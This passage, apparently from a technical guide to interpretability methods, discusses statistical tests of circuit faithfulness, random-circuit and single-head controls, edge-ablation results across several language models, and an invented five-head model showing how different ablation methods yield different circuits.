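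| Sufficiency | The chance that the circuit is more faithful than a random one is below 90%. | rejected | All four, against random circuits of some sizes |
| Partial necessity | The chance that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one is at most 90%. | rejected | All four, against random circuits drawn from the rest of the model |

Shi and colleagues count the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but they report in their appendix that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from random ones. The greater-than circuit was clearly not minimal, since about half of its edges could be removed without any loss of faithfulness. In the IOI circuit, about 20% of the edges could be removed without loss.

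The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the other half passes. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits did so on 10% or fewer. All four therefore fell short on most prompts, but the test doesn't show by how much.

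In the first three tests, the null hypothesis favours the circuit, so a circuit passes when the evidence against it is too weak, which is more likely with a small sample. The induction circuit was the only published circuit to pass the independence test. Its p-value was 0.669, compared with 0.01 for the IOI circuit, but the measured dependence was 0.001 for both. The induction data had only 40 passages, which may have been too few for the test to detect a relationship. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real fault.

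Comparisons with random circuits avoid this problem, but their difficulty depends on the random circuits used. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But a random circuit that includes each edge with 90% probability contains all of a 50-edge circuit only about 0.5% of the time. Almost every random circuit therefore lacks some of the candidate circuit's edges, and it tends to lack more of them when the candidate is larger. The induction and docstring circuits, which are smaller, were more faithful than random circuits at 30% of the model's size.

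The partial necessity results also depended on where the random circuits came from. The docstring circuit no longer passed when they came from the whole model instead of the part outside the candidate. For the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model with outputs from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating the candidate circuit alone. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

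Shi and colleagues suggest that their minimality test gives a principled way to set ACDC's threshold. The test replaces an arbitrary number of logits or units of KL divergence with a comparison that readers can interpret, but the researcher still chooses the 90% figure, the significance level and how to draw random edges. They warn that researchers could try several set-ups and report the one that gives the result they want.

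### Controls for a single head

The same approach works for one head, though there are few controls. If researchers ablate head 9.9 and then each of the other 11 heads in layer 9, head 9.9 can at best rank first out of 12. An irrelevant head would rank first by chance one time in 12, or 8%. Comparing head 9.9 with all 143 other heads in the model lowers this to 0.7%, but the controls then include heads from early layers, which may have quite different effects when ablated.

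If every head is tested this way, about seven of the 144 will rank in the top 5% even if none of them matters. The usual correction for multiple tests would require a probability below 0.05/144, or about 0.035%, which a ranking of 144 heads can't reach. There are many more sets of heads to compare, but a result for a set doesn't show that each head in it matters.

Punzo and colleagues ran this comparison on edges. They ablated the 20 highest-ranked edges in each model, then control sets of 20 from ranks 21 to 200. The test is demanding because the control edges also ranked high in the search. The table shows the remaining faithfulness, where 1 is the full model and lower values mean more damage.

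| Model | Top 20 edges ablated | Most damaging block of 20 consecutive ranks | Most damaging of 100 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

The gap is large in every model, even though the table shows the most damaging controls rather than average ones. The top 20 edges clearly matter more than the controls on these prompts, but it is less clear why. One of the most important edges runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and no control set contains a comparable one. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the verb, so corrupting this edge probably corrupts most of the information later layers receive about the verb. Any task that depended on the verb might then fail, even one unrelated to people and things.

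The same bottleneck may explain why Punzo and colleagues found no backup circuit. After removing the top 20 edges, they searched the rest of the model again, and no circuit they found had a faithfulness above 0.06. If information about the verb can't get in, a backup further on can't use it. They claim only that the circuits are relative to the task, and that their search doesn't rule out every kind of redundancy.

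### Five heads in an invented model

A small invented model, in which every head's role is known, shows how far the results of ablation can differ from those roles. Its score is the logit difference between Mary and John, and it has five heads:

- **A** adds 3 to the logit difference.
- **N** adds −1/3 of whatever A wrote, so it normally subtracts 1.
- **B** adds 1.4, but only if A is silent.
- **P** raises the logits of both names by 3.
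- **G** writes a constant that A and B need in order to work.

The clean score is 3 − 1 = 2. In the name-swapped prompt, John is the right answer, so A writes −3 and N writes +1. B writes nothing on either prompt, and P and G each write the same thing on both. The mean is taken over equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, so it is zero for A, N and B.

| Ablated | Zero | Mean | Resampled from the name-swapped prompt |
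|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1.4 | 1.4 | −2 |
| N | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| P | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If researchers include every head whose ablation lowers the logit difference by at least 1, zero ablation gives a circuit containing only G, resampling gives one containing only A, and mean ablation gives an empty one. All three experiments are correct, but none gives a list of the heads that produce the answer.

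**Head A.** Both kinds of ablation result support the claim that the model uses A to choose between the names, but neither measures A's direct contribution, which is 3. Zero and mean ablation lower the logit difference by only 0.6, because N stops subtracting 1 and B starts adding 1.4 (self-repair). Resampling lowers it by 4, because A now promotes John, N opposes John, and B adds nothing. It would therefore be wrong to report either drop as A's share of the behaviour, which would be 30% or 200%.

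Ablating head N raises the score, so its output lowers the logit difference on these prompts. That is a reason to include N in an account of how the model arrives at 2, but to leave it out of a list of heads that support the answer. If a researcher sets A to zero first, ablating N changes nothing, which suggests that N opposes what A writes and has no effect of its own.

Ablating head B alone never changes the score, so single ablations can't distinguish it from a head that does nothing. Zeroing A alone gives a score of 1.4, and zeroing both heads gives 0. This supports the claim that B compensates when A is inactive, but not the claim that B contributes on a normal run. Resampling never reveals B's role, since A is active on the swapped prompt and resampling both heads gives the same result as resampling A alone.

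Zero-ablating **head G** lowers the score to 0, while the other ablations leave it at 2. The model therefore depends on something G writes, but not on any part of it that differs between the two prompts. These results don't show whether G writes this constant signal only on such sentences or on all text. Replacing G's output with its mean over ordinary web text would help to separate these cases. If the score stayed at 2, G would probably be writing the signal on all text, and it would belong to the circuit only if the question covers how the model works at all.

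**Head P** has no role in the choice between the names, because the logit difference stays at 2 however P is ablated. Like the name-raising head described earlier, it may still help the model to produce a name. Only zero ablation shows this effect here, lowering both names' logits by 3.

In this model, a one-at-a-time search can keep the wrong head. Suppose the search uses zero ablation and permanently removes any head whose removal lowers the score by less than 1 logit. If it tests B first, it removes B because the score doesn't change, then keeps A because removing A would now lower the score from 2 to 0. If it tests A first, the score drops by only 0.6, so it removes A and then has to keep B. The second circuit still scores 1.4, but its answer comes from B, which contributes nothing on normal runs. ACDC's usual order would avoid this mistake because it tests later heads first, and B must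 come after A to respond to it.

### Wording the claim

"Head A belongs to the circuit" leaves out nearly everything that determined the result. A defensible claim names the head, the token positions, the prompts, the replacement, the metric, the size of the effect and its spread. For the invented model, with invented sample figures, it might read:

Replacing head A's output at END with its output on the name-swapped prompt lowered the logit difference between the two names by an average of 4.0, from 2.0 to −2.0, on 500 IOI prompts not used to select the head. The drop was between 3.1 and 4.9 on 90% of the prompts. No other head in the same layer caused an average drop above 0.3.

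Each part of the claim rules out a mistake. Readers need to know what replaced the head's output to interpret the loss of 4.0, because zero ablation would have given a loss of 0.6. Naming the position keeps readers from assuming that the head matters throughout the sentence, and the comparison with other heads shows that the effect isn't general damage from ablation.

The prompts limit how far the claim extends. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the words that counted as answers, their GPT-2 circuit was right 5% of the time and the full model 86%. A claim about animacy in general would have been wrong, but the claim about the original sentences still held.

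Spread matters because a precise average can still describe many prompts badly. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the score by 0.5 on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.1, so the mean drop is almost certainly above zero. But if the effects are roughly normal, ablating the head raises the score on about 31% of prompts. These results support the claim that the head helps on average, but not the claim that it moves the right name to the output.

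Measuring a head's effect on the same prompts used to select it exaggerates the effect. If all 144 heads had a true effect of zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.26. Measuring the effect on fresh prompts removes this bias. Punzo and colleagues, for example, used 500 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and the remaining pairs, at least 3,800 per model, to test it.

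Claims that a head does *not* belong need the same details, plus the smallest effect that the experiment could have detected. Bayat Makou and colleagues give such a figure for their finding that copying circuits don't specialise by word frequency. Depending on the model, their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, so smaller differences may exist. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow two different rules and confirmed that the circuits for the two rules diverged. Researchers studying a single head could similarly report that ablating it changed the logit difference by less than, say, 0.05, and whether they also ablated it together with the heads it might back up.
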